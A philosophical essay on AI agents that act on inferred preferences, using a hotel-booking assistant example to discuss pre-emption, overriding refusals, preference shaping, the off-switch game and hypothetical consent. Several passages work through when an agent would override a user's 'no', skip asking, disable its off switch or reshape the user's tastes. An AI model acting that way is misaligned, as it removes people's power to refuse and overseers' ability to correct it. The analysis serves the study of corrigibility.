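# Acting on inferred preferences and the value of being able to disagree

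## Inferred preferences, and how an agent that acts on them can remove disagreement

An AI agent acts on an inferred preference when it decides something for a person based on what it has concluded they want, although they have not decided it themselves. Recommender systems have long picked films and advertisements this way. Agents that can also pay and book are now on the market. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) describes an assistant that learns about its users and can reserve a hotel, a restaurant or an entire trip. Does acting on inferred preferences take away a person's capacity to reject, meaning their effective power to refuse, stop, undo or contest what the agent decides for them? And is that capacity worth having in itself, or only because agents make mistakes?

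Both questions arise in a stock example from the philosophy of AI, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, has to decide whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel without being sure that she would like it. Suppose that some years later Rob has Alice's mail, her photographs and every booking she ever made, and has stopped asking her. Rob puts tickets in her calendar, she travels, and she likes every trip. If someone asked her whether anything was wrong, she would probably say no. But none of these trips depended on her saying yes, and it is not obvious whether she has lost something or just saved time.

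### How an agent infers what a person wants

The oldest evidence is choice. Economists speak of revealed preferences, the ones an observer reads off what a person picks. Much of machine learning does the same thing with a model of slightly unreliable choosers, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c. U(c) is the choice's utility, a number for how much the person prefers its result, and E marks an expected value, since results are uncertain. β measures how reliably the person takes the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. The software works backwards from choices to utilities. Alice usually paid extra for a direct train, so it looks for utilities that would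 make her choices likely and treats the occasional journey with two changes as noise. The same model applies to ratings, because a person who marks one of two answers as better has also made a choice.

Conversations are a richer source of information about preferences. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds a profile of a user from their past chats, which ChatGPT then uses in later answers. In the company's example, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore and gets a plan built around wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners, none of which the request mentioned. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, on OpenAI's own tests, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

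When there is little data on a person, software can infer their preferences from data on similar people. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) applies collaborative filtering, the technique behind "customers like you also bought", to predict which permissions a user would give an agent. This is a purer case than predicting choices of films or hotels, because the software is predicting consent itself.

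The hardest inferences use one kind of choice to predict another. In *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026) consider the request "Book a flight for my trip", which omits nearly every detail. An agent can ask for the details, or it can infer that the user wants economy class because they eat in cheap restaurants, visit free attractions and rent compact cars, even though their history contains no flights. With the full history and no hints from the current conversation, GPT-5 scored 21 out of 100 on inferences of this kind, and 53 when the missing detail had already recurred in the history. A memory method that checks each guess about the user against all past behaviour raised those scores to 40 and 82. GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, so the gap between the two kinds of task is more informative than the scores themselves.

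Better models will not remove every source of error, because the same behaviour can fit more than one preference. Woodward (2026), in Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns that hundreds of photographs at a golf course may lead the assistant to conclude that the user loves golf, when the user loves his son, who plays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to the more general result that, without some assumption about the errors people make, we cannot rule out from their choices that they systematically choose what they want least.

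When an agent has too little evidence about what a user prefers, the model's own leanings can decide instead. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 language models choose between New York hotel listings. On identical tasks, the average price of the rooms they picked ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on the model. This spread gives an idea of how much room there is for a model's leanings to be mistaken for the user's, though it does not measure how badly a personalised agent would do, because the tasks included no traveller's history.

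### Satisfaction, silence and the power to refuse

An outcome satisfies a person's preference, in the sense used here, if it is what the person prefers, even if they do not feel satisfied and did nothing to bring it about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the idea that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences "preference matching". They reject it as a general aim, but allow that it can be reasonable in narrow matters where people know how they weigh one good against another, such as travel planning. Alice's case is therefore favourable to the agent, and if something is missing even there, confusion about her values does not explain it.

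Rob's clean record could mean any of several things, which are easy to run together:

- No disagreement occurs. Alice looks at each booking and judges that it is what she wants.
- No disagreement reaches anyone. Alice thinks the hotel in Lisbon was a mistake and keeps it to herself, perhaps because complaining takes an hour on the telephone.
- Alice has no capacity to reject. Whatever she thought of the booking, she could not have stopped it or undone it.

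Any of these can occur without the others. Alice may have a cancel button that works perfectly and never want to press it. She may also object loudly to a non-refundable ticket and achieve nothing. A log with no cancellations or a high satisfaction score is compatible with all three descriptions. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI, argues that users who have gradually handed over their judgement may be entirely content, so a regulator has to ask whether alternatives were really available and "whether disagreement was possible". Alice's sense of being in charge is no more reliable as evidence. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that a person can still feel in control while their actual power to affect the world shrinks.

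People may also fail to disagree because they never learn that there was anything to disagree about. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on everyday questions and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. In twenty of the scenarios, the answer depended on the user's own priorities. With neutral memory, the models chose for the user without setting out the trade-off in only 0–3% of answers. After one stored line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 38% of answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, while GPT-6 Luna stayed at 3%. Asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two small children, the Gemini model told the user to take the train and gave two reasons for it, but none for flying. The user had asked for brevity earlier, about something else, and the assistant treated that as permission to choose.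 The samples are small (40 answers per model and condition) and the models differed widely, so the results don't show that assistants with memory do this in general.

### Pre-emption, reinterpretation and shaping

Alice can lose her capacity to reject while her tastes are forming, before she has decided anything, or after she has said no.

**Pre-emption** means that the agent acts before the person it acts for has had a chance to decide or object. For example, a fare to Porto drops at two in the morning, Rob buys Alice a non-refundable ticket, and she finds out at breakfast. How much she loses depends on how easily she can undo the purchase. If Rob had bought a ticket she could return within a day, and told her so, she would have kept most of her ability to decide. She would have kept little of it if cancelling cost her £300.

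Pre-emption can also hide the errors it causes. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test for agents that work with simulated users, includes what it calls triggered preferences, which a traveller would voice only after seeing some piece of information, such as that one of the flights serves a meal. If Rob buys a flight without a meal before Alice sees the options, she never voices the preference, and the record Rob will learn from next time contains one more flight without a meal. Language models wrote the preferences in the test, so it does not show how common triggered preferences are among real travellers, though most people could give an example of their own.

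As one remedy, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes that by default an agent may not begin a task on a user's behalf, and that when the user is away it should hold the decision for them or decline the task. It also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions in the user's place.

In **reinterpretation**, Alice can state her disagreement, but Rob treats it as evidence about what she wants, which other evidence can outweigh. Suppose Rob proposes a week's walking in Madeira and she refuses. Rob's records show that she turns down trips when she is tired but enjoys them once she is there, so it concludes that her refusal doesn't reflect what she wants and books the trip. Neth shows how an agent could do this without malfunctioning. If the channel between Alice and Rob is noisy,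 so that a "yes" sometimes comes through as a "no", then waiting for her answer and obeying it may not be the best way to give her what she wants.

The textbook section *Preferences* separates stated preferences, which people express, from revealed ones and from idealized ones, which people would hold with perfect information and judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss systems that infer what people "would come to want" if they thought harder. They offer this as a partial answer to the fact that people learn, and they do not propose overriding anyone's refusal. But an agent that ranks Alice's idealized preferences above her stated ones has a standing reason to override her refusals. It counts as reinterpretation only when the agent overrides her. Engadget mentions an AI concierge that booked a hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller who was flying to Naples in Italy. An agent that asks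 "did you mean Italy?" also suspects an error, but it leaves the decision to the traveller.

**Shaping** needs no override, because the agent changes the person's preferences so that she never objects. Alice used to like slow trains and family guesthouses. Chain hotels are easier to book and more predictable, so Rob shows her more of them, moves the guesthouses down the list and later drops them. After three years she prefers chains. Her cancel button still works, but I think she has lost an effective power to refuse, rather than merely stopped using it, because such a power includes a judgement that the agent did not manufacture.

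Neth mentions the incentive for this in passing. Rob might do well to change Alice's preferences so that they become easier to satisfy, and an agent that always lets her switch it off could still do that. There is also no agreed line between shaping preferences and ordinary influence. Friends and guidebooks change people's tastes too, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. *New circumstances, new values?* illustrates the difficulty by imagining a ten-minute conversation that is pleasant but also powerful enough to rewrite a person's goals. Most people approve of conversation and condemn brainwashing, but they have never had to judge an act that was both.

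None of this is a necessary result of satisfying preferences. An agent can predict Alice's preference correctly and still defer to her by proposing the booking and letting her approve or reject it. Agents already on sale do this. Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* describes Google's Gemini agent finding a flight to Cancún, then asking the writer whether to go ahead before buying it. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live booking in which the customer approved the flight and the amount, and the payment would have failed if the details had not matched that approval. There is pressure to stop asking because questions take time and fares can expire while the agent waits for an answer.

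### The agent that never errs

Something has instrumental value because of what it brings about. Any value it has apart from that, including as a part of something valuable such as freedom, is intrinsic. Alice's power to cancel has instrumental value when it saves her from the wrong Naples. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), describes agency as "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value", which appears to be an instrumental account, though a very broad one. Something can also have both kinds of value.

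In ordinary life it is hard to tell whether Alice's veto matters only because it corrects mistakes or for some further reason too. Real agents misread golf photographs and book the wrong city, and preventing such mistakes is reason enough to keep the veto, so any further reason makes no visible difference. We can test for one by imagining that Rob makes no mistakes, so that every booking is the one Alice would have chosen at that moment if it had asked her and shown her the options. We must also assume that Rob has not shaped her, since an agent could otherwise become infallible by changing Alice until she fitted its predictions. If Alice would still lose something by losing her capacity to reject bookings, that capacity has value beyond correcting mistakes; otherwise, its value lies only in correcting them.

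A loss in this case would not by itself show that the value is intrinsic, because choosing may teach Alice what she likes or keep her able to choose when Rob is unavailable. The test could also mislead, because people asked to imagine an infallible agent may still doubt that it is infallible and report that doubt as an objection of principle. Participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) were uneasy about very accurate inferences as well as wrong ones, which suggests that accuracy is not the only concern. But those inferences were about personal information, so the unease may have more to do with privacy than with who decides. The test also assumes that there is a fact about what Alice would have chosen, and there may be no such fact for Rob to infer if she has no preference between Porto and Madeira until she sits down and picks one.

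Four positions lead to different answers to the test. On the first, a refusal matters only for what it brings about, so the infallible Rob has taken nothing from Alice unless refusing did her some other good. On the second, some decisions are a person's own to make, so Alice's holidays are hers to settle even if Rob would settle them the same way. The philosopher David Enoch calls this final say sovereignty and distinguishes it from non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. On the third, freedom requires the power to contest, so Alice is unfree as long as Rob could act against her wishes and she could not stop it. Philip Pettit calls this condition domination. The fourth, that people form their preferences by choosing and objecting, is an objection to the set-up, because an Alice who never had occasion to refuse would have fewer settled preferences for Rob to get right.

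## The view that a refusal matters only for what it brings about

If a refusal has only instrumental value, Rob should respect Alice's "no" to the walking week in Madeira because doing so has good effects. She avoids a trip she would have disliked, Rob learns something about her, and she doesn't come to resent an assistant that ignores her. Without these effects, Rob could book the trip and she would have lost nothing. Stated this bluntly, the view sounds indifferent to what people say. Its defenders can answer that they start from what Alice herself wants, which is better than starting from anyone else's opinion of what is good for her.

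### Wants as reasons and refusals as evidence

A relative who thinks sea air is good for Alice might send her to Brighton against her wishes, but an agent that only satisfies preferences has no theory of her good to impose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, treats this responsiveness to preferences as a key feature of what he calls niceness. A nice agent gives other people's preferences weight of their own, so if someone does not want a thing done to them, that is already a pro tanto reason against doing it, meaning a reason that counts but that others may outweigh. If Alice wants to spend her holiday photographing railway signals, Rob has a reason to book her a room in Crewe, whether or not anyone has shown that her wish is wise.

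Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, the theory that an agent should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together, partly because of cases involving sadists. He also thinks people should mostly leave each other alone within their own spheres, even where someone else could make better use of what is in them. So a defender of the instrumental view can use his premise that other people's wants count directly, but can't cite his conclusions in support.

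On this view, a refusal is also evidence. Alice usually knows more than Rob about what she wants, so when she says no, the most likely explanation is that the booking would go against her wants. An agent that cares only about satisfying her wants will therefore usually do as she says, without needing a separate rule. This explains much of what people ordinarily think about refusals. We take a considered "no" more seriously than one mumbled half asleep. A new colleague should ask before ordering lunch for us, whereas a husband of thirty years can often just order. Both comparisons turn on how much the other person would learn from the answer, and a theory that gave every refusal the same weight would need some other explanation for the difference.

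### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave these ideas a mathematical form. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring people's goals from their choices. It is a flawed way to build a helpful machine, because a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted their goals would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for them.

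In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. In each round, both get

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ. The robot has only a set of probabilities for what θ might be, which it revises as it watches what she does.

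Since the human and the robot share the reward, both gain when the robot learns θ. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask, though neither was programmed to. One of the paper's examples shows how this can change behaviour. A human and a robot make office supplies, and each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, but a robot that read this as a strong preference would then make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that correctly reads this as near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50.

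A refusal can also benefit the person who makes it by revealing what she prefers, even when accepting would not have been a mistake. For example, Alice might turn down a hotel she would have mildly enjoyed so that Rob learns she would rather stay somewhere smaller.

For years, researchers could solve only small versions of such games, with about ten preference parameters and a robot collecting lemons on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends them to building tasks in a world like the video game Minecraft, where there are about 10^400 possible goals. This is closer to the situation of an agent working out what a person wants from a holiday.

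### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a machine unsure of its goal would behave differently. In the paper's model, the machine can act at once, do nothing (the same as switching itself off), or propose the action and defer to the human.

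Let U be the utility of the action for the human, with zero for doing nothing. She knows U and the robot does not. If she judges correctly, she approves when U is zero or more and rejects when it is negative. The robot can then reason that if she approves, the action is good for her and it gets to carry it out, while if she rejects it, the action would have been bad for her and it is just as well that she stopped it. When the robot expects the action to be good on balance, the gain from deferring rather than acting at once is

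Δ = P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]

or the probability that she would dislike the action, multiplied by how much she would dislike it on average. This is the harm that her refusal prevents. (If the robot expects the action to be bad on balance, it would otherwise do nothing, and the gain consists of the good actions that she rescues.) Δ is never negative. It is above zero as long as the robot gives some probability to her liking the action and some to her disliking it, so a very confident robot would still have a reason to ask.

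The result depends on the robot treating her decision as information. If it treated her pressing the switch as a random event, it would never do better by waiting.

### What asking is worth

Neth works through the hotel example with numbers. Rob thinks the utility of booking could lie anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, nothing happens, and the utility is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, 8 more than booking without asking.

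Now suppose Rob gets to know Alice better, and the range narrows while the average stays at 10. The same method gives the other two rows of this table. The last column assumes that asking reduces the payoff by 2, because it interrupts her or the price goes up while Rob waits.

| Rob's range for the utility of booking | Booking unasked | Asking first | Gain from asking | Asking first, less a cost of 2 |
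|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

With that cost, Rob asks only when the range is widest. With a range of −10 to 30, it books without asking, although it still thinks there is a one in four chance that Alice will wish it hadn't. With a range of 0 to 20, asking would be pointless even if it cost nothing. Rob doesn't know how much Alice will like the hotel, but it is sure that the utility isn't negative, and asking has no value once the agent is sure of the sign.

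In the off-switch game, the better Rob becomes at inferring what Alice wants, the less reason it has to leave her the power to say no. If its inferences were perfect, it would remove that power to save her a few seconds. This is awkward for anyone who hoped the game would protect her capacity to reject, but someone who holds the instrumental view can accept it, because on that view a veto that could never prevent anything bad or bring about anything good is only a delay.

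However, knowing a person's preferences exactly is not enough for a robot to be sure of the sign, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it may still lack some fact that she has. Rob may know that Alice loves the hotel but not that her sister's baby is due that week. Their model also rules out keeping Rob permanently unsure as a fix, because an agent with more doubt than its evidence warrants asks more often but chooses worse, and the loss grows with the number of options. A designer could instead give Alice's utility a term for being asked, which *The Off-Switch Game* does not include, so that the gain from asking would not vanish with Rob's uncertainty about hotels.

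A different design separates the wish to stop the agent from everything else the person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an assistance game in which preferences about shutting the robot down must be independent of preferences among outcomes. In such a game, Rob's certainty about hotels would not settle whether Alice wants it to stop. But the designer imposes that independence, and someone who thinks refusals matter only for their results would ask what purpose it serves.

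### When an uncertain agent still does not defer

Neth argues that even real uncertainty does not guarantee deference, partly because an agent may not want to learn. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation, and the off-switch result relies on similar reasoning. But Good assumed a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities by the standard rule, called conditionalization. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, since an answer could mislead it. An agent that doesn't assign exact probabilities may also prefer not to ask. Conditionalization is also too hard to compute in general, so a real agent will only approximate it. If the agent doubts how it will react to an answer, not asking can sometimes be rational.

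The other difficulty is that answers can be wrong, and not only because a noisy channel garbles them: Alice may be lying or deceiving herself. Neth takes a Rob who is already fairly confident, with a range of −10 to 90, so that booking unasked is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Let ε be the probability that her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. Asking is then worth

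0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 + 0.1 · ε · (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

and this drops below 40 when ε passes about 1.2%. If Rob expects slightly more than one wrong answer in a hundred, it does better by its own lights to book without asking. The same calculation for the ranges in the table shows how much this depends on confidence. With a range of −40 to 60, Rob goes on asking until nearly 31% of her answers are wrong, and with −10 to 30 until 10% are (leaving out the cost of asking). As its confidence grows, Rob can put up with fewer and fewer mistakes from Alice.

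Rob could also listen to Alice and then decide for itself. Neth shows that with ε at 2% this is better for Rob than deferring, but only because it would book the hotel whatever she said. After a "no", Rob still puts the probability that she really doesn't want the hotel at about 84%. It overrides her and books anyway, because a 16% chance of missing out on 45 outweighs an 84% chance of losing 5.

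The example is somewhat unfair to Alice. It makes her just as likely to give the wrong answer about a hotel she would love as about one she barely cares for, and people mostly slip up where little is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* includes a human who errs in that more lifelike way. If Rob's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve, the gain from deferring to her is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

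μ is the utility Rob expects from the action, and σ² is the variance, which measures how unsure Rob is. π(U) is the probability that she lets an action of utility U go ahead, and its slope π′ measures how closely her decisions follow what is at stake for her. C is the event that she overrules Rob's best guess. The second term is the utility Rob would expect to lose if she overruled that guess at random, and the first is the utility Rob gains because her decisions are not random. Rob does better to defer when it is unsure and she is reliable. In the paper's example of the opposite case, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the bell curve and the particular model of error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and of the human's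 irrationality.

A more charitable model of human error moves the point at which Rob stops asking but doesn't remove it, and where it lies still depends on Rob's prior beliefs. Neth thinks this defeats much of the purpose of the off-switch game, which was attractive because designers didn't have to specify exactly what people want, since the machine would let them correct it. If the machine might not let them, they have to get its initial beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. In the paper's high-stakes case, adapted from Russell, Rob is confident about a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and it goes ahead without asking anyone.

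The off-switch game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this condition alongside well-judged uncertainty and a human whose refusals carry real information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. The condition matters a great deal for agents like Rob that infer preferences from records, because Rob's records of Alice offer many ways to find out what she wants without involving her in the decision.

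### Obeying people who make mistakes

An agent that knows a person makes mistakes has to choose between following her order and acting on its own estimate of what she wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice in a repeated game. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot learns about her preferences only from her orders. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers which preferences best explain her orders so far and takes the action that best satisfies them.

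If the robot has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of it, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better unless she always gives the best possible order. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. A less rational human eventually gains more from such a robot, but she has to wait longer because it learns less from her orders. Since everyone makes mistakes, anyone who wants machines that always obey must accept worse results.

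All this assumes that the robot's model is correct. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features the human cared about, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too much, and the human could end up worse off than with blind obedience. Suppose Rob tracks price, star rating and distance from the station, and Alice refuses a cheap, central four-star hotel because its owner once sacked her brother. If no preferences about price, stars and distance could make her refusal sensible, Rob has to treat it as a mistake. The more her reasons depend on things Rob can't represent, the more irrational she looks and the less Rob obeys her. In the simulations, adding features the human did not care about did much less damage. The robot became more obedient and still outperformed blind obedience.

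Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect the problem. When their robot has only one order to explain, it should nearly always find some preferences that make the order right, and so obey it. It can therefore obey every order for a trial period and check whether it would have chosen the same action based on each order alone. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. A version with a trial period of ten orders did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues recommend building robots that eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but err on the side of obedience until then.

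The simulations modelled humans as equations, so the results cannot show how often real assistants would wrongly override people. They do give the instrumental view a better defence of refusal than the hotel calculation does. Rob can't tell from its own confidence whether its model of Alice has left something out, so it has reason to obey her more often than that confidence suggests. The defence is still that refusal protects against error.

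### Whether anything is left over

Defenders of the instrumental view also argue that a refusal has no value beyond its results. One argument is that choice has drawbacks. In "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that an extra option can leave people worse off even if they don't have to take it, contrary to what many assume. Deciding takes time and effort, and people who could have chosen otherwise become responsible for the result. An option can also expose them to pressure. Course notes on the article from Pomona College give the example of a college with a liberal alcohol policy, where students may drink because they have lost their excuse not to. Alice could lose an excuse in the same way. While Rob books her work trips without asking, she can tell her manager that the system put her on the nine o'clock train. Once her manager knows she can veto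 a booking, he can press her to take the five o'clock train instead.

According to *Do We Have Too Much Choice?*, several prominent theorists hold or seem to assume that beyond a certain level, additional choice improves neither wellbeing nor autonomy. The evidence that it does harm is weaker than commonly believed. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 studies of "choice overload" in 2010, they found an average effect close to zero, with harm in some studies and benefit in others. Those studies mostly concern shoppers facing long lists of products, whereas Alice's question is whether she can reject the one hotel that Rob has picked. A veto she is free to ignore takes much less of her time than choosing from a catalogue or approving every booking. But the pressure from her manager exists even if she never uses the veto.

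The burdens something brings cannot settle whether it has intrinsic value, because it can be good in itself and still not be worth the trouble on a given day. Friendship, for example, can be good in itself even though it takes up a lot of time. But Dworkin's cases do show that a defender of intrinsic value cannot simply recommend more choices everywhere, and has to say how much trouble the power to refuse is worth.

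A second argument concerns a power that is never used. Suppose two Alices take the same trips and enjoy them equally, but only one has a cancel button, which she never presses. It is hard to say what the button has added to her life. The instrumental view can supply part of the answer, since a fire extinguisher is worth having even if the house never burns down. The political philosopher Ian Carter similarly compares freedom with money, which is useful to people who don't yet know what they will want to buy. The button may also lead Rob to book more carefully.

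None of this helps once Rob is infallible. But the argument then relies on the assumption that only what actually happens can be valuable, and a believer in intrinsic value has no reason to accept that. Some things people care about depend on what would happen in other circumstances. If a friend would have abandoned me had I fallen ill, I had a worse friend than I thought, even if I always stayed healthy. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that agency is similar, because a person who picks one option when she could have had others also rejects those others, which someone with only one option cannot do. If the first Alice knows about the button and lets a booking stand, she has in a small way decided on it. The two sides disagree about whether that decision is worth anything, so the example of the two Alices cannot settle their dispute.

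Refusals can also be mistaken, and they can hurt other people. Alice may turn down the last flight before a storm because she misread the date. If respecting her refusal strands her at the airport for three days, it seems odd to insist that something valuable happened. But a power can be valuable even if its owner sometimes uses it badly, as most people believe of the vote. Rob can also tell her that she has the wrong day and ask again, which is better than obeying in silence or booking the flight anyway. And Rob may be the one that misread the date. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, accept that a machine that always does as it is told is not useful and may be unsafe, but they add that machines are sometimes wrong too, and that in certain cases human operators should not accept their non-compliance.

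Harm to others is a reason to limit what a refusal can cover. If Alice travels with her brother Ben, her veto over the hotel also restricts his holiday. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that try to maximise the total benefit to several people who want different things. In that setting, one person's refusal is weighed against what the others want, and each person has a reason to exaggerate. Ben, for example, might claim to hate every hotel without a pool. The paper examines how far people will mislead the robot when they can only do so by making choices they themselves dislike, which gives them some reason not to lie. Defenders of intrinsic value can accept these limits, because a right to refuse one's own hotel room doesn't include a right to refuse other people's. Carlsmith, who wants people to stay out of one another's spheres, thinks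 that preventing serious harm can justify entering them.

### Handing the decision over

The deepest argument concerns people who do not want to decide. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people often prefer to leave a decision to someone else, and that this is itself a choice. They may be busy, know too little, or find the subject dull. If Alice tells her assistant, Rob, to book whatever it likes and not to bother her, Rob overrides her by continuing to ask. Joseph Raz's theory of authority also gives a reason to delegate, since a person may do better by following someone else's directives than by acting on her own judgement. So anyone who values Alice's choices has to value her choice to stop making them, and it seems to follow that she can lose the power to reject bookings without losing anything that made that power worth having.

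This last step overlooks whether Alice can still take the task back. Rob's bookings are legitimate because she decided to let it book, and that decision was about the future. Eight years later she may have different tastes and a different job. If she can take the task back whenever she likes and doesn't, she is still in some sense having Rob arrange her travel. But if she can't, her only connection to the bookings is what she said eight years ago. Delegation may therefore be an exercise of autonomy only while the person can revoke it. John Stuart Mill argued similarly about an extreme case in *On Liberty* (1859), where he claimed that a man who sells himself into slavery does not exercise his freedom by doing so, because he gives up all use of it beyond that single act.

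A good objection to this is that people often bind themselves irrevocably, and some of those commitments are among the most autonomous things they do. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. A person who buys a non-refundable ticket so that she can't back out of visiting her father has also deliberately given up a power to refuse. But Ulysses knew in advance that he was refusing one temptation, the Sirens' song, and only until the ship had sailed past. Alice's instruction to Rob covers every trip she will ever take, including trips for reasons she can't yet imagine. An irrevocable commitment to something definite can be fully her own, but it is much harder to say that of an open-ended transfer of decisions she has never considered.

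An agent like Rob therefore cannot delegate decisions to itself on Alice's behalf. If Rob concludes from her short replies that she would rather not be asked, it may well be right, but it has inferred a preference about who decides, and she has still not decided anything. Her power to revoke a delegation also has to be usable in practice. Alice might keep the legal right to dismiss Rob, but if Rob holds all her passwords and loyalty accounts and a record of her bookings that no other assistant can read, dismissing it would take her a month of evenings.

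Someone who holds the instrumental view can accept all of this as practical advice. People change and agents make mistakes, so a delegation that Alice can't take back will probably go wrong eventually, which is reason enough to keep it revocable. A delegation to the infallible Rob would never go wrong. Rob would follow every change in her tastes, and if she came to want to book her own trips, it would hand the job back the same day. But it would do so because it had concluded that she wanted the job back, and if it had concluded otherwise, she could not have made it return the job. Anyone who thinks Alice is still missing something must believe that it matters who decides, apart from how well the decisions turn out.

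## The view that some decisions are a person's own to make

People who hold this view can grant that Rob books exactly the trips Alice would have booked, and still object that the decision was not Rob's to make. A natural reply is that Rob's inferences are accurate, so Alice would have said yes to Porto and seems to lose nothing when Rob doesn't ask. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning that a person has not agreed to something but would have under some stated condition. Whether it can stand in for actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) argues that actual consent matters for more than one reason, and that hypothetical consent can serve only one of them.

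### What someone would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent does seem to count in some cases. A patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent, which she can't give, but she would have consented if she had been awake, and most people think the doctors may go ahead. In another case, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a stranger who has no time to explain holds him back. The man would have agreed to that if he had known the bridge was unsafe.

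One objection is that consent is a power, and a power changes nothing until someone uses it. Alice can make it permissible for her neighbour to take her bicycle by telling him he may. If she never told him, the fact that she would have doesn't make it permissible. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same objection to hypothetical contracts, which he thought were not contracts at all.

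Another objection is that hypothetical consent does no work even where it is present. The patient would have consented because she wants to live, fears death and cares about people she would leave behind. But those are already reasons for the doctors to treat her. Enoch turns this into what he calls the Transitivity Argument, which runs as follows for the patient:

1. The doctors may give the transfusion in virtue of her hypothetical consent.
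2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the doctors may give the transfusion in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Anyone who thinks a refusal matters only for its results can readily accept this conclusion. On their view, Rob may book Porto because Alice will enjoy it, and the fact that she would have said yes is only evidence that she will. Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent can be evidence. For example, a Christian who asks what Jesus would do can treat the answer as a guide to what is right without thinking that the answer makes it right. But Enoch thinks hypothetical consent is sometimes more than evidence.

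The two objections are stronger together. If hypothetical consent is meant to show that the patient has authorized the treatment, it fails, because it shows only that she would have. If it is meant to show that she has good reasons to accept the treatment, the doctors could cite those reasons without mentioning her consent.

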